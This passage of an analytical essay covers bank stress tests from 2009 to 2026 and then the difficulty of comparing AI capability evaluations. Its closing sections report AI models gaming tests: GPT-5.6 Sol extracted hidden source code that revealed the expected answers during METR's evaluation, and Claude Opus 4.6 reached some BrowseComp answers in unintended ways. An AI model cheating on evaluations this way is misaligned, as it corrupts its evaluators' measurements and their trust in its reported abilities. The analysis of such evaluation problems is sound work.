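Sales of new shares, such as those by Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley the day after the results, are more direct evidence of confidence because buyers put in their own money. However, the ten banks had to raise capital whether or not conditions were good. The sales therefore show that there were buyers, but not whether they would have bought a month earlier at a lower price.

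Several banks also announced plans to issue long-term debt without a government guarantee, which the chairman of the Federal Reserve called a positive sign. Lenders who bought this debt accepted the risk of default. The banks had their own motive for issuing it, because they had to show that they could borrow without a guarantee before they could repay the Treasury's capital.

Later research mostly supports the view that the results gave investors new information, but the findings vary. *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Sahin, de Haan and Neretina, 2020) studied US tests from 2009 to 2015 and found that share prices generally rose after the results, while default insurance consistently became cheaper. The effects were smaller and statistically weaker after 2009, as one would expect if disclosure matters most when investors are frightened. It also found that tested banks'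 shares became less sensitive to the overall market after nearly every release.

Heitz and Wheeler note that event studies of American and European tests have reached mixed conclusions about how informative the announcements were. Findings on the 2009 test also differ, and at least one analysis found that the May results had no effect on share returns. Averaging returns across banks can hide the effect of the results. If one bank's shares rise by 10 percent because its result was better than expected and another's fall by 10 percent because its result was worse, the average change is zero, although investors learned something about both banks.

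Sahin and colleagues describe work by Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner that avoids this problem by measuring the size of each price movement, regardless of direction. Price movements and trading volume were unusually large on most disclosure dates, especially for riskier banks. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner also found no sign that analysts had stopped following the banks or become less accurate in their forecasts, which is evidence against the fear that official results would displace private research.

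*Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* instead measures how much credit rating agencies disagree about the same bank. Disagreement fell after the release of US test results between 2009 and 2019, which suggests that the disclosures helped professional analysts as well as traders. But the finding covers a decade of tests, so it can't isolate the effect of the 2009 test alone.

### Other explanations for the recovery

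Officials at the banks, rating agencies and regulators told GAO that the release of the method and results had strengthened confidence. Tarullo went further and said it had played an important role in stabilising the financial system. But several other things happened in the same weeks:

| Date in 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–25 February | The government plays down nationalisation and sets out the backstop |
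| 9 March | The S&P 500 share index reaches its lowest close of the crisis |
| 18 March | The Federal Reserve announces much larger purchases of mortgage securities and government bonds |
| 9 April | New accounting guidance gives banks more freedom in valuing securities |
| 7 May | The agencies publish the stress test results |

The share-price recovery fits least well with a strong claim that disclosure restored confidence. By the close on 7 May, before the results came out, the S&P 500 had risen by about a third from its low. Investors may have been anticipating good results, but shares in companies unconnected to the test rose too. Peristiani and colleagues report that when the results came out, Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, said they were less severe than some had expected partly because markets had improved and people worried less about a deeper recession. His account partly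 reverses the usual explanation, in which the test helped the recovery.

The Federal Reserve's bond purchases could also have raised confidence in the banks. On 18 March 2009 it said it would buy up to $750 billion more in mortgage securities and up to $300 billion of long-term government bonds. Such purchases lower interest rates, which lets borrowers refinance more cheaply, helps support house prices and raises the value of securities that banks already own. These effects would have made banks safer even without the stress tests.

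The accounting change probably reduced the losses banks reported on some securities, and bank shareholders had wanted it, so it could have lifted bank shares in April. But it did not make the stress test easier to pass, because supervisors had rejected the new guidance in the more adverse scenario. It therefore does not explain why the supervisors' estimates were no worse.

An event study is a good way to separate the stress test's effect over a few days from these other explanations. The market low and the announcements of the bond purchases and accounting guidance all fall outside the three-day periods around 24 February and 7 May, so they cannot have caused the abnormal returns. Peristiani and colleagues also used a period starting twelve days before the results, which would catch earlier leaks, and found much the same effect.

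The same short periods make it impossible to say how much of the recovery the test caused. If a bank's shares had fallen from $100 to $25, an abnormal gain of 12.8 percent would add about $3. That is a large gain for three days but a small part of the $75 loss. Over a longer period, the tested banks' shares began to outperform those of the next fifty banks about a week after the February statements. Peristiani and colleagues think this may be because the fifty had no explicit promise, but they add that investors were also worried about those banks' commercial property loans.

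The effect of the government backstop is the hardest to separate from that of publication, because the backstop was part of the programme from the start. On a simple average, the weaker banks gained nearly twice as much in February as in May, and the February gain came from promises about how the government would treat them. Investors already knew those promises by May, so the May gain must owe something to the results or to the way supervisors had applied the rules. But investors might have reacted very differently to the same results if they had still feared nationalisation. The evidence supports the claim that the results helped weaker banks once the government had made its intentions clear, but not the claim that publication alone ended the panic.

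Morgan, Peristiani and Savino seem to have become more cautious. Their 2010 paper suggested that the stress tests had helped quell the panic, but the abstract of the 2014 journal version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, claims only that the tests produced valuable information about banks.

### Credibility and future disclosure

Hirtle and colleagues warned in 2009 against giving too much credit to publishing the results for investors' positive reaction. Investors may have reacted well because they found the results credible. The total loss looked reasonable beside other forecasts, the process seemed thorough, and the banks already considered risky did worse than the others. Individual banks' capital needs were also close to expectations. Nobody knows how investors would have reacted to a shocking result at a bank they trusted.

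This caution fits the evidence on share prices, since investors had already largely identified the weaker banks. That also makes the success harder to copy, because people readily accept results that match their beliefs, but the most useful finding might be one that contradicts them. Openness and credibility are still hard to separate completely, since outsiders could judge whether the loss rates were reasonable only because the agencies published them. A bare statement that the banks needed $75 billion would probably have convinced fewer people.

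Tarullo thought disclosure would have lasting benefits because outside criticism could improve the supervisors' methods and investors would have better information about loans that are hard to value. He also worried that in normal times, without public capital available, news of a bank's capital shortfall might cause needless trouble. He set out three options for later tests.

Supervisors could publish the assumptions, the methods and every bank's result, as they did in 2009. Tarullo expected this to bring the largest benefits and risks. Frequent publication might reduce the risks, because a bank's condition would have less time to deteriorate unseen between tests. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a test during the Covid-19 pandemic, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti defended full publication in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, arguing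 that disclosure is the main point of a supervisory stress test.

The second option was to publish the assumptions and methods but keep each bank's result confidential, while requiring the largest banks to disclose more about their own risks. Investors could then run their own tests rather than focus on a single official number. But supervisors would not have checked or standardised the banks' figures, so investors would face a milder version of the problem they had in February 2009, when they could not tell whether two banks' accounts were comparable.

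The third option was to publish the methods and the combined results for all banks. Japan's financial regulator did something similar in 2002 and 2003, after a long banking crisis, when it published the total difference between the banks' assessments of their loans and its own stricter ones. Many large banks then increased their reserves, and confidence in the system appeared to improve. In one respect this was more open than the American release, which did not show how far supervisors had corrected the banks' figures. However, investors cannot tell from a total which banks are weak. By 2009 American investors had mostly worked that out, but they would still have had to guess how the $75 billion capital gap was divided. Peristiani and colleagues found that the size of each bank's gap was news to investors.

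## What later bank stress tests show about the design

The 2009 exercise was run only once, with all its parts in place, so its success cannot show which of them mattered. Later tests left some of them out. European authorities published results for individual banks in 2010 and 2011, but they had less power to correct the banks' figures and no shared fund to cover capital shortfalls. The Federal Reserve made its own test annual, without a promise of public capital.

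### Two European tests that failed to reassure investors

In 2010 investors feared that Greece and several other euro-area governments might not repay their debts, and banks across Europe held large amounts of those governments' bonds. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought together the national supervisors, coordinated a test of 91 banks that held 65 percent of the European Union's banking assets. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that seven of the banks would fall below the minimum, by €3.5 billion in total. Five were Spanish savings banks, according to BIS's *EU bank stress tests*, and the other two were Hypo Real Estate of Germany and the Agricultural Bank of Greece.

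The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in 2011 and ran a stricter test. It used a narrower measure of capital, core Tier 1, which excludes most instruments that are partly debt.

| | US, 2009 | EU, 2010 | EU, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Capital still to be raised | $74.6bn | €3.5bn | €2.5bn |
| Minimum after the adverse scenario | 6% Tier 1 and 4% Tier 1 common | 6% Tier 1 | 5% core Tier 1 |
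| Who checked the banks' figures | Joint teams from three federal agencies | National supervisors, then CEBS | National supervisors, then the EBA |
| Promised public capital | Treasury programme for all nineteen | Funds in some countries | Left to each country |

The 2011 shortfall was small partly because banks raised capital before the results came out. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) shows that on balance sheets from the end of 2010, twenty banks would have had a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. The authority let banks count capital they raised by the end of April 2011, and they raised about €50 billion. American supervisors had made a similar allowance in 2009.

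Several banks that passed soon needed help. Ireland asked for an international rescue in November 2010, four months after the first test. In March 2011 a new Irish test found that the country's four largest banks needed €24 billion. Schuermann, one of the three economists who had assessed the 2009 exercise for the New York Fed, writes in *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime* (2016) that the European test had cleared all four. But the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) counts only two that had passed and then needed large amounts of capital.

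The 2011 test failed in a similar way. Dexia, a Belgian bank, kept core Tier 1 capital above 10 percent in the adverse scenario, more than twice the minimum. In October 2011, three months after the results, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it. Bankia, a large Spanish bank, also passed, and Spain nationalised it in May 2012.

### The treatment of government bonds

Banks keep some government bonds in a trading book but most in a banking book, where bonds they plan to hold until repayment stay valued at roughly their original cost. The 2010 test reduced only the value of bonds in the trading book. The reductions ranged from 4.2 percent for Slovenian bonds to 23.1 percent for Greek ones.

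Suppose a bank held €10 billion of Greek bonds, including €1 billion in its trading book. The test would have reduced the value of only the trading-book bonds, by 23.1%, for a direct loss of €231 million. If the same reduction had applied to all the bonds, the loss would have been €2.31 billion. CEBS acknowledged that its method, which relied on market interest rates, excluded the possibility that a government would default.

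In 2011 banks also had to set money aside for the bonds in their banking books. For the lowest-rated bonds, the EBA suggested a 36.15 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss if they defaulted, which is an expected loss of about €14.50 on every €100. Across all the banks, provisions for banking-book bonds came to €11.5 billion, and losses in trading books came to another €10.5 billion.

In *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, a comparison of the American and European exercises, Ong and Pazarbasioglu write that the 2011 European test left out the banking book. The EBA's report shows this is wrong, but they were right that the test treated the banking book too leniently. When Greece restructured its debt in March 2012, private bondholders gave up more than half of the face value.

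The EBA justified its assumptions as consistent with the European Union's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. An official test that assumed a default would have contradicted that commitment. American supervisors did not have this problem in 2009, because no government had promised that house prices would not fall.

### Which 2009 feature was missing?

The European recession scenarios were not unusually mild. Ong and Pazarbasioglu measured each growth shock against how much growth over two years normally varies. Growth was 1.0 standard deviation below the baseline in the American scenario, compared with 1.3 in Europe in 2010 and 1.5 in 2011.

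The adverse scenario in the 2010 European test produced losses of 4.4 percent on lending to companies and 2.1 percent on lending to households and small businesses, compared with a two-year loan loss rate of 9.1 percent in the American test. Some of that difference is reasonable, because American banks held more credit card debt and subprime mortgages. But a test that assumes a severe recession is still a weak test if its models project small losses.

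Optimistic profit estimates also mattered, because profits offset losses. A bank with €10 billion of each loses no capital from them, however bad the recession. In the 2009 test, the American banks' estimated profits covered 61 percent of their losses on average, and only 16 percent of the banks could cover all their losses. In the 2011 European test, the average was 75 percent, and 42 percent of the banks covered their losses in full.

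This points to how the results were checked. For the large cross-border groups, the 2010 results came mostly from the banks' own models. National supervisors challenged those results, and CEBS then compared them across countries. In 2011 the EBA added more checks and sent figures back over three rounds. For example, if a bank projected higher net interest income in the adverse scenario, the EBA capped it at the 2010 level. But the EBA still relied on national supervisors to judge the quality of loans and the output of banks' models. *Banking's Final Exam* adds that the coordinating bodies had small staffs, limited authority to challenge data and no power to compel a bank to raise capital. They also depended on the same national supervisors who had missed the problems before the crisis.

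Later national tests suggest how much outside checking could change a stress test's results. In Ireland, the consultancy BlackRock Solutions estimated loan losses in 2011, and the central bank published those estimates beside its own. In the European Banking Authority's 2011 test, five Spanish banks fell below the minimum capital level, but the national authorities said at the time that the banks would have passed if the test had counted general provisions and later capital measures. In 2012, consultants, auditors and property valuers hired by Spain found that seven of fourteen banking groups needed a total of €57 billion in capital. The Irish and Spanish economies were also getting worse, so better checking cannot explain the whole change in results.

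Europe also lacked a common backstop. Governments could not agree on a joint fund before any of the three European tests from 2009 to 2011. Enria (2011), the EBA's chair, said in *Publication of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test Results* that vulnerabilities had to be addressed at national level. A weak bank in a heavily indebted country therefore had to rely for rescue on the government whose bonds had helped to weaken it.

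Spain comes closest to showing the backstop's effect separately from the stress test's. In June 2012 two consultancies published independent estimates of the banks' total capital needs, but investors remained unconvinced. According to Ong and Pazarbasioglu, sentiment improved only in July, when Spain signed an agreement for European rescue money. However, the European Central Bank announced in August that it was prepared to buy government bonds, which also calmed markets. Ong and Pazarbasioglu's case for Ireland is weaker. They date the recovery in Irish bank shares to September 2011, when the International Monetary Fund reported good progress, rather than to March, when the test results appeared.

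European regulators published more than the Americans had, including each bank's holdings of government bonds by country, so lack of disclosure was not the main problem with their tests. In 2011 they added the bonds' maturities and released the data in spreadsheets. Investors could apply their own loss rates to the bonds, which made the official total look too small to believe.

I would not rank the two remaining features, outside checks and rescue money, from this evidence alone, because Ireland and Spain added both at almost the same time.

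The two are also connected, as Schuermann argues, because supervisors without a credible backstop have a reason to find smaller capital shortfalls. Dexia needed a different kind of test, one that assumed a loss of funding. It depended heavily on short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing, but the 2011 test assumed only that funding would become more expensive.

### The American test becomes annual

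In March 2010 Tarullo said that the Federal Reserve did not yet plan to keep publishing results as part of its continuing supervision. That September GAO found that the Federal Reserve had no criteria for judging how demanding the assumptions in banks' own stress tests were. By then Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year.

Early in 2011 the Federal Reserve reviewed the capital plans of the nineteen banks tested in 2009 but did not publish each bank's result. It began publishing individual results from these reviews in March 2012, when fifteen of the nineteen stayed above all the capital minimums even after their planned dividends and share purchases.

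Schuermann distinguishes a crisis test like the one in 2009, which is meant to get capital into banks, from a test in normal times, which is used to decide whether to let capital out. In the annual test, the Federal Reserve could stop a bank with a weak plan from paying more to its shareholders. This needed no public money, but it works only while banks have capital worth keeping.

Since 2020, each bank's stress test result has directly affected its capital requirement. Suppose a bank's common equity falls from 12 to 9 percent of risk-weighted assets in the test, and a year of planned dividends equals 0.5 percent. Its stress capital buffer is the 3-point fall plus the dividends, or 3.5 percent, added to a basic minimum of 4.5 percent. The buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 percent, and the largest banks face a further surcharge.

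The Federal Reserve also made the data collection permanent through a set of reports called FR Y-14. Banks file details of individual mortgages and credit card accounts every month. Every quarter they report on securities, trading positions, revenue and business loans of $1 million or more. A separate report contains the banks' own projections under the scenarios.

Once it had regular data, the Federal Reserve could rely on its own models instead of combining them with the banks' estimates. From 2012, it published results from its own models, which it applied in the same way to every bank. This left banks little room to bargain over individual figures, but it also meant that any error in a model affected all the banks' results.

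The scenarios also grew, from three variables in 2009 to 28 by 2014, and the trading shock of 2015 had about 24,000 parameters. For the 2026 test of 32 banks, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) assumed that unemployment would rise by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices would fall by about 30 percent, and commercial property prices would fall by 39 percent.

### Predictable results and banks that adjust

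In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found an almost perfect correlation between the losses projected for the same banks in 2013 and 2014. They also found high correlations between the losses in the different 2014 scenarios, and suggested using more varied scenarios to learn more.

If a bank's loans and the scenario hardly change, a reliable test should produce nearly the same result each year, so high correlation between years is not necessarily a fault. But investors learn little from a result they could have predicted from last year's, and a bank can work out what the test penalises.

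Banks make the opposite complaint, that their requirements jump from year to year, and both can be true. Suppose a bank's losses are 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets and its revenue is 5 percent, so its capital falls by 3 points. The next year, losses are 8.4 percent and revenue is 4.6 percent. Each figure has changed by less than a tenth, but capital now falls by 3.8 points, over a quarter more than before.

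Some evidence suggests that banks prepare for the test date. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick, Schorno and Tehranian, 2020) found that tested banks' capital ratios rose more than untested banks' in the quarter that supplied the starting figures, and that the increase reversed in the next quarter. The banks tested in 2009 had no opportunity to prepare in this way.

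Other adjustments are harder to judge. *Stress tests and small business lending* (Cortés et al., 2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests moved lending away from riskier areas and charged more for small loans. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, because smaller banks took a larger share. Some of the risk had moved to lenders outside the test, though a regulator might still welcome safer large banks.

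### One model for every bank

A shared model can also make banks more alike. Falk Bräuning and José Fillat found in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (2019) that the tested banks' loan portfolios had become more similar since the annual tests began. Banks with poor results tended to move towards the portfolios of banks that had done well. Each bank became better diversified, but they diversified in the same way, so their combined portfolio became more concentrated.

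Bank-by-bank results cannot reveal this problem. If ten banks cut back on credit cards and buy the same kind of business loan, each may look safer. A shock to those businesses would then hit all ten together. The study shows that portfolios converged, but other rules changed over the same years, so the tests may not be the only cause.

In a 2013 speech, Bernanke gave a related reason for keeping the models partly secret. He warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the official model and share its mistakes. Schuermann makes the same argument for letting banks build their own models. Supervisors who have their own models can also learn from how the banks' models differ from them.

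The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the clearest example of the risk of a fixed official model. Their regulator set their required capital using a stress test written into a public rule. Schuermann calls the result a spectacular failure, because the regulator left the test unchanged after it took effect in 2002 while the mortgage market changed. The government took control of both companies in September 2008.

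One remedy is to give banks a common scenario and ask each to write another aimed at its own weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's annual review did this, and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Committee Releases Study on Capital Regulation* recommends a similar mix. The common scenario makes it possible to compare banks. The tailored one can reveal a risk that only one bank has, but it is useful only if someone checks that it is severe enough.

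### What the test missed at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, had never gone through the Federal Reserve's stress test. Its parent company had about $210 billion of assets, more than twice the size threshold for the 2009 exercise.

In 2018, Congress raised the size thresholds for stricter regulation. Under the rules that followed, banks with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets generally took the test every two years. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company crossed the $100 billion line in 2021 after growing very fast, but its first test would have been in 2024, because the rules measured average size over four quarters and then gave new entrants time to prepare. The size threshold and long delay worked especially badly in this case because the company's rapid growth was itself a danger sign.

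An earlier test might not have helped much. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed a deep recession with short-term rates near zero, in which its bonds would have held their value or gained. But the Federal Reserve raised rates from near zero to above 4 percent during 2022.

By the end of that year, the bonds it planned to hold until repayment were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and its total equity was about $16 billion. Capital rules did not count those losses unless the bank sold the bonds, so its official capital could have looked sound even in a scenario with rising rates.

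The bank then ran out of cash because its depositors withdrew their money. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 9 March customers withdrew over $40 billion, and by the next day they had asked for about $100 billion more. Like the 2009 forms, the annual test measured capital and did not model such a run.

In 2024 the Federal Reserve also examined how large banks would fare under sudden funding pressure and persistent inflation, but the results did not affect their capital requirements.

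### The dispute over publishing the models

From 2012 the Federal Reserve published results and general descriptions of its models, and from 2019 it also released loss rates for groups of loans and for sample portfolios. It did not publish everything a bank would need to reproduce its own result. Once the results set legally binding requirements, banks had a stronger case for seeing how the Federal Reserve had calculated those results.

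On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups sued the Federal Reserve in federal court in Ohio. They argued that it was setting capital requirements using scenarios and models that the public had never had a proper chance to comment on. The day before, the Federal Reserve had announced that it would seek comment on both and consider averaging results over two years. It proposed the averaging in April 2025, and in October 2025 it proposed publishing its models.

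The banks' argument has practical as well as legal merit, because outsiders can find mistakes, as SunTrust did in the Federal Reserve's arithmetic in 2009. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made this point in February 2026, when the Board left the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in response to comments.

Banks could use a published model to find the risks it underestimates. Suppose the model assumes a 5 percent loss on all business loans with a certain rating, but loans to one industry with that rating would lose 8 percent and pay higher interest. A bank could fill its portfolio with those loans and increase its profits without increasing its capital requirement. If several banks did so, their portfolios would also become more alike. Public comment can slow corrections to the model, because the regulator has to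 explain and defend each important change.

The Board settled its position on 30 September 2026. It approved the final rules by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) presented them as a way to improve transparency and make capital requirements less volatile. A Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, gives the main changes:

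- The Board will ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models.
- The rules define the models for the 2027 test.
- Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.
- From 2028 the buffer will use the average of a bank's last two results.

The Board expects these changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Arithmetic supports the estimate of half, because averaging two years of results would halve the typical change in a bank's requirement if its results varied independently from year to year. But averaging delays the response to a real change. If a bank takes more risk and its result rises from 3 to 5 percent, its requirement rises only to 4 percent in the first year.

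Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave regulators relying on results that lacked credibility. His concern is plausible, but there were no results to check it against at the start of October 2026, because the Federal Reserve had not yet run a test under the new rules.

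## Why AI developers' capability results are hard to compare

Several people have proposed supervising AI developers the way regulators supervise banks, and some would include a stress test. Kathryn Judge discusses the tests of early 2009 in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for a Microsoft series. Like Hirtle and colleagues, she thinks supervisors were willing to be rigorous because of the government backstop, for which Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion. Michael Barr also stressed the backstop's importance in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025).

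In the opinion article *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* (roughly, "AI companies need close supervision"), Chris Hughes starts from today's annual bank test instead. Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, wants a new regulator with its own supervisors inside each frontier developer. The regulator's stress test would present each company with scenarios it had not seen before, in which AI systems had gained control of power grids, payments or transport. The company would have to prove that its staff could override the systems or shut them down.

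This would test human control rather than capability. A drill has the advantage of a clear pass or fail, but it can only show that staff can stop a system in the situations the examiners thought of. Hughes also writes that the Federal Reserve keeps its scenarios secret so that banks cannot rehearse, but it publishes them months before the results. It did keep parts of its models secret for a long time.

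Developers have made proposals too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Anthropic's proposal is modeled on aviation rather than banking. The institute's main criticism is of OpenAI's proposal, which specifies some legal elements in detail but leaves the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors mostly still to be established.

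A more basic objection to copying bank capital rules is that AI companies do not finance the economy, so it is unclear why they should hold money in reserve. In an online discussion of one such plan, *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, its author conceded this point but still thought reserves would work better than fines. But a bank's capital absorbs the losses a stress test measures, while a developer's reserves could only pay compensation after an AI system had done harm.

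"AI stress test" can also refer to a test of financial firms rather than AI developers. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* describes a parliamentary committee's call to test how banks and other financial firms would cope with market shocks caused by AI.

### One model, two harnesses

A test that compares developers needs figures that mean the same thing for every developer. ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard that is even when one outside body does the testing. It is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying moves. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people.

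OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, the foundation that runs the benchmark published two very different scores for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. The full results also vary with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

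| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scores 34 points higher than its best result with the Standard harness. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

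OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, after investigating the poor results of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

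ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it tests every developer's model the same way, while OpenAI prefers settings close to those in its products. Each choice is reasonable for a different purpose. Someone assessing a dangerous ability should care more about the higher figure, since an attacker would use the better harness. Ranking two developers requires either one harness for both or evidence that each tried equally hard to build a good one.

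The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra's score of 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Sol and Opus 5 scores came from the Standard harness, and a footnote disclosed that Astra's came from a different one. Astra still leads on a like-for-like comparison with Sol, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives as 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent. The article also acknowledges that TNW had itself repeated the mismatched comparison.

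In other cases the models' ranking can change. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) looked at Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model, had a lead over the Claude models that narrowed or reversed when all the models used the same harness. Even then, GPT-5.5 scored about 81 in one organisation's run and 83 in another's.

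### Tasks, attempts and budgets

Two tests of the same ability can also differ greatly in difficulty. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. If one developer reported only ExploitBench and another only ExploitGym, it would be very hard to tell from their scores which model was more dangerous.

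Developers often report results on different tests. OpenAI's launch table has five cybersecurity tests and columns for four rival models, but only five of the twenty places for a rival's score are filled. Some of the tests are OpenAI's own, so rivals could not have reported results on them. Public tests have a different weakness, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but its official score with the same harness was 7.8 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, to reduce this risk, the foundation reports top scores only on tasks it has not fully released.

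Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Sol solved 55.9 percent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. An outsider cannot calculate one figure from the other. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9 percent chance of success, Sol would solve about 96 percent within four attempts. The real figure is much lower because Sol solves some tasks reliably and others almost never.

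OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort settings, which also raises scores a little. Suppose six settings are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 2 points. The best of the six scores will then average about 2.5 points above the true level. A rival's score from a single run doesn't have this upward bias.

Time limits can change a ranking too. Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of Anthropic's documentation, that Opus 5 came close to the company's Mythos 5 on two cybersecurity tests when both had two hours, but fell behind when they had six. On ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own models, though it says this made little difference. A cap on the number of turns had a larger effect in OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, where Sol scored 5.5 percent with a 300-turn limit and 11.5 percent with fewer limits.

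### Safeguards and model versions

Safeguards can make a capable model look weak. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that make it refuse some requests, and Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, Fable refused 20.9 percent of the trials, which the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then took over, and the combined score was 84.3 percent. If Opus passed 70 percent of those trials, Fable passed about 88 percent of the ones it attempted, and if Opus passed 80 percent, Fable passed about 85 percent.

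OpenAI handled Claude Fable's refusals in three ways in its launch table. For ExploitGym, it used Mythos scores in place of Fable's. For one health test, it let Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. It left Fable out of three biology and chemistry tests because the model refused most of the questions. Each choice is defensible, but a reader who skipped the footnotes would not know that the "Claude Fable" scores were produced in different ways. Scores with safeguards off are usually more useful for measuring dangerous abilities, because safeguards can fail or be removed, while scores with safeguards on are better evidence of what ordinary users can do.

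A developer may also still be changing the model and the settings when it publishes results. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 very hard mathematics problems, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed twice within about a day, from 87.8 to 78 percent (a difference of about four problems) and then to 83 percent. Sol's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and then went back to 12.2.

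OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that re-running tests under different conditions also served marketing. The changes are weak evidence of manipulation because they did not all favour OpenAI; two Anthropic models gained on a health test. They are better evidence that a published score depends partly on how the test was run.

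### What counts as a success

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure that looks more like a common unit. METR times skilled people on software tasks and uses those times to estimate a model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more than any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

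| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures differ so much because only a few tasks are long enough to test a model this capable. If the model passes them, the estimate rises sharply. If METR discards them, it has almost no evidence about long tasks, and the top of the estimate's range is more than five years of full-time work.

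METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for a measure of useful work, but a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other scores from OpenAI when it judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

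Small scoring choices can differ even within one document. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic corrected two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. It marked three such answers wrong in the single-model version. In the version with several copies working together, it found eleven such answers, blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and eight answers were still correct. Both scores fell by 0.24 points. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered the second score by almost 0.9 points.

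### Different scales of danger

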